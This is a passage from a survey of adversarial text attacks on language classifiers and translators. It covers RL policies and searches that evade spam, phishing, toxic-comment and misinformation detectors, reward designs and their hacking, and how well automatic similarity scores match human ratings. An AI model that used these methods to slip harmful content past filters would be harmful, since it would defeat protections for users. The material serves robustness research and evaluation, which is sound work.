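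Lai and colleagues add a second round trip that starts from the victim's translation. Let $d_{\text{src}}$ be the relative loss of BLEU on the first trip and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ the loss on the second, each compared with the same trip for the original pair. They blame the victim only if

$$d_{\text{src}} > \beta \quad \text{and} \quad d_{\text{tgt}} < \gamma,$$

that is, if the first trip goes badly and the second goes well, which suggests that the helper can handle this text. In an English–French experiment, the second condition removed 10% of the examples, and training on the remainder gave a translator with 36.36 BLEU on noisy text, compared with 35.73 without the filter. The victim performs the last leg of the second trip, so its own errors there can cause the test to discard a real failure. Lai and colleagues used the test to filter the results of a search, but it could also serve as a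 gate in a reward.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a rewriter on a reward without any human translation. A quality-estimation model reads the rewritten sentence and the victim's translation of it, and predicts how good the translation is. The reward for a drop in predicted quality $q$ is

$$r_{\text{difficulty}} = \operatorname{clip}\big(5\,(q(x) - q(x')),\, -2,\, 2\big),$$

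to which they add weighted terms for length, meaning and grammar. The score for English–Italian translation fell from 0.63 to 0.48, whereas asking the same language model for harder sentences, without training it, left the score at 0.64.

Human ratings confirmed that the translator did worse on the rewritten sentences. They were needed because the drop could have come from fooling the quality-estimation model. Ten German speakers rated translations into German, a language not used in training. On a 100-point scale, translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3, while the naturalness of the English fell from 67.1 to 60.0.

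Zogaj and colleagues trained another rewriter with a reward from a model that predicts difficulty from the source sentence alone. This rewriter achieved the best score on predicted difficulty, but translations of its output scored 0.66, slightly better than translations of the original text. Because the reward left out the translation model, the rewriter produced sentences that only looked difficult.

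Even the successful rewriter got worse with further training. At step 2,000, its most common word pair appeared 30 times in the test set. By step 3,500, "high high" appeared 1,965 times. The translation score had mostly kept improving as the text deteriorated, so Zogaj and colleagues chose the earlier version by monitoring grammar, naturalness and variety.

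## Policies that choose word edits and how far they transfer, 2020 to 2024

A generator that writes whole sentences can fill them with repeated words such as "high high". From 2020, several researchers kept the original text and trained a policy only to choose which word to change and how. This leaves far fewer possible outputs. For the twelve-word film review, with ten substitutes for each word, there are 226,721 possible versions if the policy may change at most three words, and about three trillion if it may change every word. A generator that writes twelve words freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10^{48}$ possible outputs. Perturbation size is also easy to measure, because it is the number of edits.

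Each edit produces a complete text that the victim model can score, so the policy can receive a reward after every edit instead of only at the end. However, this requires one query per edit.

### A new policy for every sentence

The version of Zang and colleagues' method that uses output probabilities keeps two sets of probabilities for the sentence under attack. One set determines which words to replace, and the other determines which substitute to use for each word. Within each set, all options start out equally likely. The program draws up to a quarter of the words and replaces them one at a time, querying the victim after each replacement. The state is in effect the partly edited sentence, and an action is a word together with its substitute. If the label flips, the attack ends. Otherwise, replacement $t$ earns

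$$r_t = P_l(x) - P_l(x_t),$$

where $P_l$ is the victim's probability for the correct label and $x_t$ is the text after $t$ replacements. REINFORCE then updates the probabilities, crediting each replacement with its own reward plus a discounted share of the later ones ($\gamma = 0.4$).

This reward measures the drop in probability from the original sentence, so it also credits replacements that have no effect. Suppose the first replacement lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.75 and the next two leave it unchanged. All three receive a reward of 0.20, and adding the discounted later rewards brings their credit to 0.312, 0.28 and 0.20. If the reward measured the drop since the previous replacement, the credit would be 0.20, 0 and 0. The error partly averages out over repeated attempts, because a useless replacement sometimes comes first and then receives no immediate reward.

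Zang and colleagues compared their method with three searches, and in each comparison both methods used the same substitutes. The table shows the average number of queries per text, first for the search and then for the learned policy.

| Search | ALBERT, sentiment | XLNet, news topics | RoBERTa, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 366 → 84 | 640 → 78 | 228 → 48 |
| Particle swarm | 178 → 81 | 212 → 93 | 72 → 39 |
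| Greedy search | 101 → 93 | 173 → 153 | 86 → 47 |

The policy also had higher success rates than the searches. But much of the query saving depends on which search it is compared with. Compared with greedy search, the policy used only 9% fewer queries on sentiment and 11% fewer on news.

When the victim model returns scores, the "attack history" that Zang and colleagues' method learns from consists of earlier attempts on the same sentence. Only the version for victims that return just a label carries anything over from one sentence to another. Its reward is −1 for every failed attempt, which gives the policy very little to learn from, so they first train the policy against a different victim, BERT, whose probabilities they can read. This requires a policy that applies to more than one sentence, so a small network on top of a frozen BERT model chooses which words to replace, and each word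 in the vocabulary has one set of substitute probabilities that is used in every sentence.

Across two sets of substitutes and the three victims in the table, the label-only version needed fewer queries than the score-based version in five of six cases, despite receiving less information from the victim. It therefore seems to have learned something reusable from its initial training against BERT. However, Zang and colleagues write that the same training gave the score-based version only a marginal improvement for the extra time, and they report no label-only run without it.

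### One list of edits for a whole corpus

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trains one policy for an entire collection of texts. It first deletes each of the most frequent words from every text that contains it, and counts a word as important if the deletion changes the victim model's confidence. The list of important words is the state. Each action consists of a word from the list, a type of edit and a replacement. If the action is to replace "deal" with a synonym, the program makes that change in every email that contains "deal" and has not yet fooled the victim. The policy can change each word on the list only once per episode. Training used PPO and ran for 30 episodes.

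There are 14 types of edit. Six produce typing errors or lookalike characters, such as "stanard" for "standard". Three use word similarity to replace a word or add one beside it, as when "like" becomes "such like". The other five convert currency symbols, numbers, weekdays and months between their long and short forms. Sabir and colleagues also protect some words from change. In the Enron emails these are names, web links, and email and IP addresses, because a phishing email is useless to its sender if the link no longer works. The earlier search method TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms, altered 99.10% of the links in the tweets it attacked.

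The reward for an action is the average of $r_k$ over the texts that it changes:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(P_0 - P')/P_0 + S}{e_{\text{spell}} + e_{\text{gram}} + e_{\text{edit}}} & \text{if the text passes the checks and fools the victim} \\[2ex] (P_{\text{prev}} - P')/P_{\text{prev}} & \text{if it passes the checks but does not fool the victim} \\[1ex] 0 & \text{if it fails a check} \end{cases}$$

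Here $P_0$ is the victim's probability for the correct label on the original text, and $P_{\text{prev}}$ and $P'$ are its probabilities for that label before and after the current edit. $S$ is the similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors. The three terms in the denominator are the numbers of spelling errors, grammar errors and changed words, each divided by the length of the text. The checks require a similarity above 0.60 and limit the error rates.

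The gate prevents any reward for unrelated text. But the numerator is at most 2, while the denominator can be very close to zero. If an edit reduces the victim model's confidence by 90% and leaves a similarity of 0.95, the numerator is 1.85. The lengths below are averages for the tweets and the emails.

| Text | Denominator | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 15-word tweet, one word changed, no errors | 0.067 | 28 |
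| 244-word email, one word changed, no errors | 0.004 | 451 |
| The same email with one grammar error | 0.008 | 226 |
| Email with the average error and edit rates of ReinforceBug's successes | 0.243 | 7.6 |

One grammar error in the long email halves the reward, while a drop in similarity from 0.95 to 0.61 would reduce it by only 18%. Suppose an edit fools the victim on ten emails, nine like the last row and one like the second. The average reward is then 52 instead of 7.6, so a single email can decide which edit the policy learns. The error counts also include mistakes already in the original, so the reward depends partly on how carefully the sender wrote. Adding 1 to the denominator would cap the reward at 2 and remove most of this effect.

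In a later comparison, *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) states that ReinforceBug could not guarantee a high success rate because of its high variance. The paper does not attribute the variance to the formula, but this kind of ratio would produce it.

Sabir and colleagues trained a policy against the most accurate of four classifiers on each dataset. These are the attack success rates, alongside those of TextFooler and TextBugger, a search that mixes misspellings and word substitutions:

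| Texts | ReinforceBug, training texts | ReinforceBug, held-out texts | TextFooler, held-out | TextBugger, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 33.21% | 31.80% | 20.98% | 42.42% |
| Twitter spam | 14.99% | 12.68% | 12.59% | 64.71% |
| Yelp reviews | 39.35% | 46.19% | 39.33% | 50.42% |
| Toxic comments | 31.22% | 30.16% | 16.05% | 33.99% |

TextBugger's higher rates are hard to compare with the others because its average similarity on held-out texts was between 0.59 and 0.67, so many of its successes would probably fail ReinforceBug's similarity check. Sabir and colleagues report an average advantage over TextFooler of 10% or more, but the rates in their tables differ by seven to eight percentage points.

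The policy did nearly as well on held-out texts as on its training texts. On Yelp it did better on the held-out reviews, but probably only because they were easier to attack, since both searches also did better on them. The policy processed the held-out texts in 37% to 50% less time than TextFooler because it already had its list of words and edits.

### Estimating the value of each edit

A policy tied to a list of words makes the same change wherever a word appears. A policy that takes each text as input can choose differently from one text to the next. Several of these policies use deep Q-learning. Like Guo and colleagues' soft Q-learning, it trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, where the action $a$ is now an edit to the text $s$. It has no bonus for randomness, and training moves the estimate towards

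$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the text after the edit. The program usually makes the edit with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes makes a random one in order to explore. Because the value of the next text is part of the target, an edit can earn credit for preparing the way for a later one.

Maimon and Rokach (2022), in *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers*, trained a single policy on many texts to replace words with synonyms. They call it universal because it efficiently finds adversarial examples in texts it has not seen, and they report that 500 training texts were enough for it to generalise. Earlier universal attacks on text mostly added the same prefix to every input, which looks unnatural.

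Maimon and Rokach's published code trains the policy for 25,000 episodes on 500 texts, or about 50 attempts per text, and for 50,000 episodes on 50,000 texts, or about one attempt per text. The code covers film reviews, toxic comments, medical texts and entailment, and repeats the training with three random seeds.

A student project with less data found no such generalisation. Nguyen, Chandrashekaran and Nwatu (2023), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Text Generation*, trained a Q-network on 50 news items against a RoBERTa classifier. The best run fooled the classifier on 12.24% of those training items, and performance fell sharply after about 220 passes through the data. A trained policy had a success rate of 8.7% on a set of 70 items, the same 50 plus 20 new ones.

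The percentages correspond to six successes among 49 correctly classified items and six among 69, as would be expected if the policy fooled the classifier on none of the new items. This result is weak evidence against Maimon and Rokach's, because the project had a tenth as many texts as their smallest training set and offered only one replacement for each word. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that Maimon and Rokach's success rate, which they give as 0.3 on film reviews, came from a hand-picked subset.

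In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) trained a larger Q-network, XARELLO, to attack classifiers that detect misinformation. The network combines BERT's representation of each position in the text with a vector for each of 20 possible replacements, so it compares about 10,000 edits at once for a text of 512 tokens. The reward is 1 for fooling the classifier, −1 for trying to edit something that is not a word, and otherwise the change in the classifier's probability since the previous edit. This reward avoids the misplaced credit in Zang and colleagues' version.

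During training, the agent made five attempts at each text, with up to five edits per attempt. At first it nearly always used all 25 edits. The average number needed then fell for every victim and task, most clearly in propaganda detection and fact-checking. Przybyła and colleagues also tested an untrained copy of the agent, to separate the effect of learning from that of the attack procedure. They report that XARELLO produced better examples with fewer queries than existing attacks. Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters and the most modern of the three victims, was the most vulnerable.

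### Paying for similarity and charging for queries

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT*, compared a learned policy with the search it grew out of. Their search uses LIME, a tool that removes random groups of words from a text, records how the victim's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to estimate the importance of each word. The program then replaces the important words with candidates that BERT proposes. In the learned version, called Reinforce attack, a policy tags the words to replace. Its reward has four parts:

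$$r_A = \max(P_0 - P',\, 0), \qquad r_S = S, \qquad r_Q = \frac{\text{queries}}{n}, \qquad r_P = \frac{\text{changed words}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the length of the text. The paper does not give the weights or say how the parts combine. Since the stated aim is to use few queries and few changes, $r_Q$ and $r_P$ presumably count against the policy.

If the weights are the same for every text, dividing by length lets the policy change more words in a long text for the same penalty. The penalty for ten changed words is 0.05 in a 200-word review and 0.25 in a 40-word news item, while $r_A$ and $r_S$ stay on the same scale.

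The victim model was BERT, whose accuracy on the original texts ranged from 90.9% to 97.8%. Each cell gives the figure for the LIME search first, then the figure for Reinforce attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 4.1% → 1.9% | 3.0% → 3.3% | 742 → 367 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Yelp reviews | 6.1% → 6.2% | 4.7% → 10.8% | 352 → 360 | 0.86 → 0.96 |
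| Fake news | 6.0% → 2.6% | 4.0% → 4.4% | 2,981 → 2,811 | 0.65 → 0.98 |
| AG's News | 16.2% → 15.0% | 18.3% → 15.1% | 387 → 210 | 0.81 → 0.94 |

The search alone already reduced the victim model's accuracy to a low level, so the policy mainly improves similarity. On Yelp, it changed more than twice as many words as the search, yet the similarity score rose from 0.86 to 0.96. The policy may have chosen replacements that preserve meaning, but it may also have learned to make changes that the Universal Sentence Encoder doesn't detect, since that encoder supplied both the reward and the similarity score. When people compared 50 IMDB examples with their originals, they rated similarity only 0.06 higher for the policy than for the search, on a scale from 0 to 1.

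Gao, Gu and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts a number from blog posts. The Reinforce attack raised the model's average error from 6.5 to 14.0, while an existing search method raised it to 10.5. They describe 1,000 test texts for each dataset but no separate training texts, so these results do not establish whether the policy works on texts it was not trained on.

### Four kinds of transfer

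An attack can transfer to new inputs from the same dataset, to a new dataset for the same task, to a new victim model, or to a new task. The policy itself may transfer, or only the examples it produced. If a misspelled email fools two spam filters, the filters share a weakness, but the policy that produced the email may still be useless against the second filter.

Sabir and colleagues trained their policy on 70% of the texts in each dataset and tested it on the other 30%, so their results measure transfer to new texts, not to "unseen datasets" as they write. Maimon and Rokach's results also come from new texts, as do the results Przybyła and colleagues used to monitor training. A policy that depends on one corpus's list of important words would probably do much worse on a different dataset, because the important words differ between datasets. They included "click" and "attached" in the emails,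 and "trump" and "police" in the tweets.

Li, Shi and colleagues tested their generator, which learns from search results, on a dataset it had not trained on. They used two sets of film reviews, IMDB, which has long reviews, and MR, which has short ones. When trained on IMDB, the generator fooled four MR classifiers between 84.7% and 92.3% of the time. When trained on MR, it fooled IMDB classifiers between 84.4% and 90.8% of the time. Generators trained and tested on the same dataset succeeded at least 93.5% of the time in every case.

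For new victims, Sabir and colleagues tested only finished examples. They showed each policy's successes to the three other classifiers for the same dataset:

| Texts | Character network | Word network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 47.3% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Twitter spam | 53.5% | 42.6% | 52.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 34.0% | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| Toxic comments | 70.3% | 64.9% | 72.2% |

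The average transfer rate is 46%, compared with 37% for TextFooler's examples and 32% for TextBugger's. These must be shares of the examples that had already fooled the first victim, since only 31.22% of the toxic comments did so. A transfer rate of 72.2% therefore means that about 23% of the original comments fooled both classifiers. Some of the errors may also be unrelated to the attack, because the word network for toxic comments had a balanced accuracy of only 69.05% on ordinary text, and Sabir and colleagues do not mention removing comments that it already misjudged.

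The label-only version of Zang and colleagues' method transfers a policy to new victim models. After training against BERT, it needed fewer queries than searches adapted to the same setting in seven of eight comparisons, including one of the two against a commercial sentiment service. The policy kept learning on each sentence, so these results measure the benefit of starting from a trained policy. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) tested transfer indirectly for policies that paraphrase whole sentences, by training classifiers on examples from policies that had learned against other classifiers.

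Transfer to a new task is the least explored kind of transfer. Sabir and colleagues trained a separate policy for each dataset, and Przybyła and colleagues trained one for each of twelve combinations of task and victim model. Neither study shows whether a policy trained to disguise spam would help with film reviews.

### A search with a better score

Search methods improved over the same period. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2022), in *R&R*, wrote a search that trains no policy but optimises a combined score for fluency, similarity and misclassification:

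$$C(x') = 5\min\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{\text{PPL}(x)},\, 0\right) + 20\min\big(S - 0.95,\, 0\big) + 2\min\!\left(\max_{l' \neq l} \log P_{l'}(x') - \log P_l(x'),\, 0\right).$$

PPL is the text's perplexity, as in Han and colleagues' reward for attacks on parsers. Each term is negative until its goal is met and zero afterwards, so the best possible score is zero. The weighted sum of these terms does not increase when the victim is fooled more thoroughly than necessary. It uses log-probabilities, which keep changing while the victim is still very confident.

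Both features would have helped with Wong's "dear customer" message. The table applies the formula to the three earlier outputs, using the same illustrative similarities, and leaves out fluency.

| Output | Misclassification term | Similarity term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | −18.9 | 0 | −18.9 |
| Faithful rewrite | −12.4 | 0 | −12.4 |
| Nonsense | 0 | −13.0 | −13.0 |

The faithful rewrite now ranks first, although it has not yet fooled the filter, and the fluency term would probably lower the nonsense further. No choice of weights in Wong's reward could produce this ranking. The formula that does is not limited to search, so it could also serve as a reward for a policy.

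To optimise the score, the program masks three consecutive words and fills the gap with two, three or four new ones. It chooses words that fit the context and keep the sentence's vector close to the original's. The program keeps the new text if it scores higher. If the text scores lower by an amount $d$, the program keeps it with probability $e^{-d}$, which allows edits that help only in combination with later ones. Every ten rounds, it takes texts that already fool the victim model and reverses unnecessary edits. Accepting only improvements lowered the success rate, and leaving out the reversals lowered it most.

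Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was above 0.95. Against BERT classifiers on five datasets, their search succeeded between 10.8% and 63.4% of the time. Its success rate was on average 16.2 percentage points higher than that of CLARE, an earlier search that also fills in masked words. The search is slower than TextFooler because it works on 50 copies of the text for up to 200 rounds. An attack on one short film review took 15.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.45 seconds for TextFooler.

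### Learning from a search

Li, Shi and colleagues combined search and learning without using reinforcement learning. Their search replaces words with synonyms or words that share units of meaning, and tries to minimise

$$P_l(x') + 0.01\,D + 0.1\,(1 - S),$$

where $D$ is the number of changed words. One more change is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the victim's probability for the correct label by more than a percentage point, or raises the similarity enough to compensate. They save the adversarial examples that the search finds, mask the changed words, and train a BERT model to fill in the words that the search had chosen. This is ordinary supervised training, so it avoids the noise of policy gradients. During an attack, the trained model proposes words for randomly chosen positions, and the program keeps those that work best against the victim.

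These are the results against a BERT classifier on the MR film reviews:

| Method | Success rate | Similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 94.1% | 0.85 | 72 |
| BERT as generator, no extra training | 86.3% | 0.63 | 63 |
| BERT trained on search results | 97.4% | 0.79 | 43 |

Training on search results raised the success rate by 11 percentage points and cut the number of queries by about a third, but it does not seem to explain the successful transfer between datasets. The generator trained on IMDB fooled the same classifier 85.4% of the time, slightly less often than BERT with no extra training, so the success rate could come entirely from BERT and the search around it. The transferred training may have improved similarity or reduced queries, but Li, Shi and colleagues do not report either for that test.

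Li, Shi and colleagues also ran ReinforceBug, which fooled the same classifier 81.6% of the time. The generator trained on search results had a higher success rate than ReinforceBug in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and victim, and the search alone did in all 20. This suggests that reinforcement learning is not necessary for a strong attack, but success rates depend heavily on the set-up. ReinforceBug's ranged from 74.8% to 96.7% in this comparison and from 12.68% to 46.19% in its creators' tests, which used different texts and victims.

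Success rates also depend on how success is defined. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR was 83.9% in Li, Shi and colleagues' comparison, but 26.0% when Xu and colleagues required a similarity above 0.95. A policy's success rate is therefore weak evidence about the benefit of learning unless the search method it is compared with had to pass the same checks.

Gao, Gu and colleagues' comparison with the LIME search and Przybyła and colleagues' comparison with an untrained agent come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. In the first, reinforcement learning mainly increased similarity, and in both it reduced the number of queries in at least some settings. But these query counts exclude training. XARELLO was trained on up to 3,200 texts for 20 rounds, with 5 to 25 edits per text in each round, which comes to between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. If the trained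 agent saves 100 queries per text compared with a search, it has to attack between 3,200 and 16,000 texts to offset the training queries. Przybyła and colleagues' test sets had about 400 texts.

Learning from search results also requires training time up front. Li, Shi and colleagues' generator took 19,652 seconds to train and 4,032 seconds to attack the MR reviews, while the search alone took 8,785 seconds. The generator would save time overall only after attacking a little over four times as many reviews. That is worthwhile for someone who tests the same classifier every day, but developers usually retrain a classifier on the failures they find, and a policy that has learned the old version's weaknesses may then need retraining too.

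## Whether scores for meaning and fluency match human judgement

Xu and colleagues' check passes rewrites whose similarity to the original is above 0.95, and Sabir and colleagues' check passes those above 0.60. These thresholds, like the fluency terms in a reward, mean little unless the scores agree with human readers. Most studies of this agreement examined search attacks, which public software libraries make easy to run, and only a few covered learned generators.

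### How the scores work and what fools them

Edit distance counts changes without regard to their effect on meaning. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I do not like the movie". Deleting "not" reverses the label but changes only one word in six, and in a long review it might change one in 200. "This film isn't for me" keeps the label but shares no words with the original, so edit distance wrongly scores it as further from the original than the deletion.

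Sentence-embedding cosine compares two vectors, each computed by an encoder from a whole text. Changing one or two words moves the vector only a little, whatever the words mean. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) includes an example in which a program changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the similarity computed with the Universal Sentence Encoder was still 0.93.

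BERTScore compares texts token by token. It gives every token a vector that depends on its context, $e_i$ in the original and $e'_j$ in the rewrite, and matches each token with its closest counterpart:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(e_i, e'_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|x'|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(e_i, e'_j).$$

The final BERTScore is usually the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$. Huang and colleagues explain why it misses negations using a pair of sentences like "I like the movie, though I did not watch it at the cinema" and "I do not like the movie, though I did not watch it at the cinema". The added "not" closely matches the "not" already in the second clause, so the score stays high.

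Two sentences that follow from each other should mean the same thing, so designers run an entailment model in both directions, and some later paraphrasers include this check in their reward. Guo and colleagues used the near-empty sentence "it 's ." to fool a one-way check. A two-way check should reject that sentence, but a model that relies on shared words may still accept "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor" as equivalent. The evidence for two-way checks is encouraging but limited. In *D-Judge* (2026), people judged whether 100 rewritten chatbot answers gave the same amount of usable information as the originals. Two-way entailment matched their judgements better than embedding similarity did, and 90% of the rewrites it accepted were good.

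Fluency scores look only at the rewrite. Perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x') = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(x'_t \mid x'_{<t})}\Big)^{1/N},$$

which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict. Repetition is very easy to predict. Suppose a twelve-word review has a perplexity of 50, and a generator adds "and" twelve times, each with a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole falls to $\sqrt{50/0.9} \approx 7.5$, so the padded review counts as far more fluent than the original. This may be one reason why Roth and colleagues' generator padded its reviews with "and".

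Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool apply thousands of handwritten rules, but changing "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" breaks none of them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports this rewrite from the output of the search attack TextFooler. An acceptability classifier, which learns from examples to separate natural sentences from unnatural ones, might catch "gargantuan". But it would probably accept "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" as readily as Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, because it scores each sentence without comparing it with the original.

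### What human readers made of the output

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples on whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider a pass.

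*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reported that people found its examples similar to the originals. Part of the difference probably comes from the question people were asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attacks it tested produced unnatural text and often failed to preserve the label.

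Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study, with 378 participants, nine search attacks that replace words, and over 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They then compared other rewrites with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived. These are the results for five of the attacks:

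| Texts | Labelled correctly | Thought altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People gave 28% of the adversarial texts the wrong label, a figure Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The differences between attacks matter more. TextFooler mostly preserves the label, even though it damages the meaning and its output looks suspicious, whereas people labelled the output of CLARE and BAE hardly better than chance.

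CLARE and BAE both take their replacements from a masked language model, which proposes words that fit the context but may change the meaning, such as "terrible" for "powerful". Learned policies that draw their candidates from BERT run the same risk.

The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label, although texts with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear. Penalizing the number of changed words therefore seems a poor way to preserve the label, at least for texts like these. Some developers still judge quality mainly by such measures. For example, *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of changed words and the perplexity as evidence that its search produces natural test cases.

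### How often an apparent failure is a false alarm

Huang and colleagues asked what this means for a tester. They ran four techniques that replace or alter words on sentiment, entailment and duplicate-question classifiers, producing 8,000 tests, of which 3,262 appeared to make a classifier fail. They showed 500 of these to three raters each. In 44% of cases the raters' label differed from the one the test assumed, so the "failure" was a false alarm. Only 15% of the tests both kept the meaning and read naturally. At that rate, about 1,830 of the 3,262 failures were real. (The paper says 1,435, which seems to be the number of false alarms.)

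They then checked how well automatic scores could pick out the tests that raters considered faithful to the original. The measure here is AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random faithful test above a random unfaithful one, so 0.5 is guessing. These are averages over their five datasets:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.64 |
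| SimCSE cosine | 0.69 |
| AEON | 0.75 |

AEON, their own score, tries to stop a single changed word from disappearing in the average. It computes the cosine for the whole text and for a window of about five tokens around each change, then combines them as

$$S = 0.1\, S_{\text{worst window}} + 0.2\, S_{\text{average window}} + 0.7\, S_{\text{whole text}}.$$

When a search changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece", AEON scored the pair 0.58 for similarity in meaning, far below the pass mark of 0.87. The new sentence passed on fluency, which AEON measures with a score related to perplexity, and it is fluent. Across the datasets, however, the fluency score reached an AUC of only 0.63 against people's ratings of naturalness.

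Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the causes of invalid replacements. One attack takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet without checking which sense of a word applies, so it can replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". Of the 26,600 words it replaced in news items, 75.4% were given a synonym for the wrong sense and about 20% a synonym for the right one. Candidates from BERT were worse, with an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense among its top 30 suggestions for a masked word. These figures rely on WordNet and software that guesses the sense, not on human ratings, so they probably count some harmless replacements as invalid.

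The checks that should remove bad replacements did not work well either. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news items that averaged 39 words, then measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms. Even replacing words with random common ones left similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, so Sabir and colleagues' threshold of 0.60, which uses the same encoder, probably excludes very little. Chiang and Lee also put wrong verb forms into 1,039 grammatical sentences. They introduced an average of 4.37 errors per sentence, of which LanguageTool found 0.97. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of rewrites, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

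### Text selected for its score

A score can agree with people on ordinary text and still fail on text that a program has selected because it scores well. For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidate rewrites keep their label and 100 reverse it. A similarity check accepts 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 855 and 10 rewrites. Of the rewrites it accepts, 98.8% keep their label.

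The share of bad rewrites rises when only those that seem to fool the victim model are kept. A decent classifier misclassifies perhaps 2% of the good rewrites, or 17. It also changes its answer on 80% of the bad ones, or 8, but the changed answer is correct for them. About a third of the apparent failures (8 of 25) are therefore false alarms, although the check and the candidates are the same as before.

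Search attacks already select in this way. Training strengthens the effect because a generator can learn which kinds of bad rewrite pass the check. If the check accepts some type of antonym swap half the time, that swap earns a reward in $0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$ of attempts, compared with $0.95 \times 0.02 = 1.9\%$ for a rewrite that preserves meaning. The policy gradient will favour the swap, and the generator will apply it to every new text.

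Morris attacked similarity scores directly by searching for rewrites that replaced at least three words with antonyms but kept the similarity above a threshold. One result was "however it may displease those who hate movies that blare with pop songs", where the original had "please" and "love". With a third swap later in the sentence, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored the pair's similarity at 0.92. For comparison, Morris ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers, using each score to check the rewrites. The encoder separated antonym from synonym rewrites better than BERTScore in all nine cases, though in one the margin was only 0.001. BERTScore had done better on human ratings of translations and on a public set of tricky paraphrases, so agreement on a fixed dataset was a poor guide to how well a score would work under attack.

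The same thing happened unintentionally in a stricter version of TextFooler. Morris and colleagues raised its similarity thresholds to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added LanguageTool to block grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee noticed that the new attack often just changed the form of a verb. Such changes score higher on similarity than true synonyms do, and LanguageTool misses most of the errors they cause. Morris and colleagues report that none of the rewrites contained a new grammatical error, but they also used LanguageTool to measure this.

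There is less evidence from learned generators. In the clearest case, Gao, Gu and colleagues rewarded a policy for the encoder's similarity score, and that score improved much more than people's ratings did.

### The case for imperfect scores

The scores may still be useful despite these problems. At every threshold Morris tried, the synonym attack on the classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack on the similarity score. Morris infers that most adversarial examples in the literature may be real errors by the victim model. This is probably too generous, because the comparison assumes that WordNet synonyms keep the meaning, which Chiang and Lee's count contradicts. It also measures how easy each attack is rather than how many invalid examples an ordinary attack produces. Still, Huang and colleagues' 44% also leaves a majority of real failures.

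Huang and colleagues also removed tests with low AEON scores, which cut the false-alarm rate from 44% to 26.2%. At that rate, a tester would have to read about 136 tests to find 100 real failures, instead of 179. They seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same tests, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. They also trained a sentiment classifier on extra tests, and it became more accurate and harder to attack when they selected those tests with AEON than when they selected them at random.

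Strict filters remove many apparent successes. With Morris and colleagues' thresholds, ratings for meaning on film reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. Many of the removed successes were presumably invalid, but a strict threshold also rejects good rewrites that use different words.

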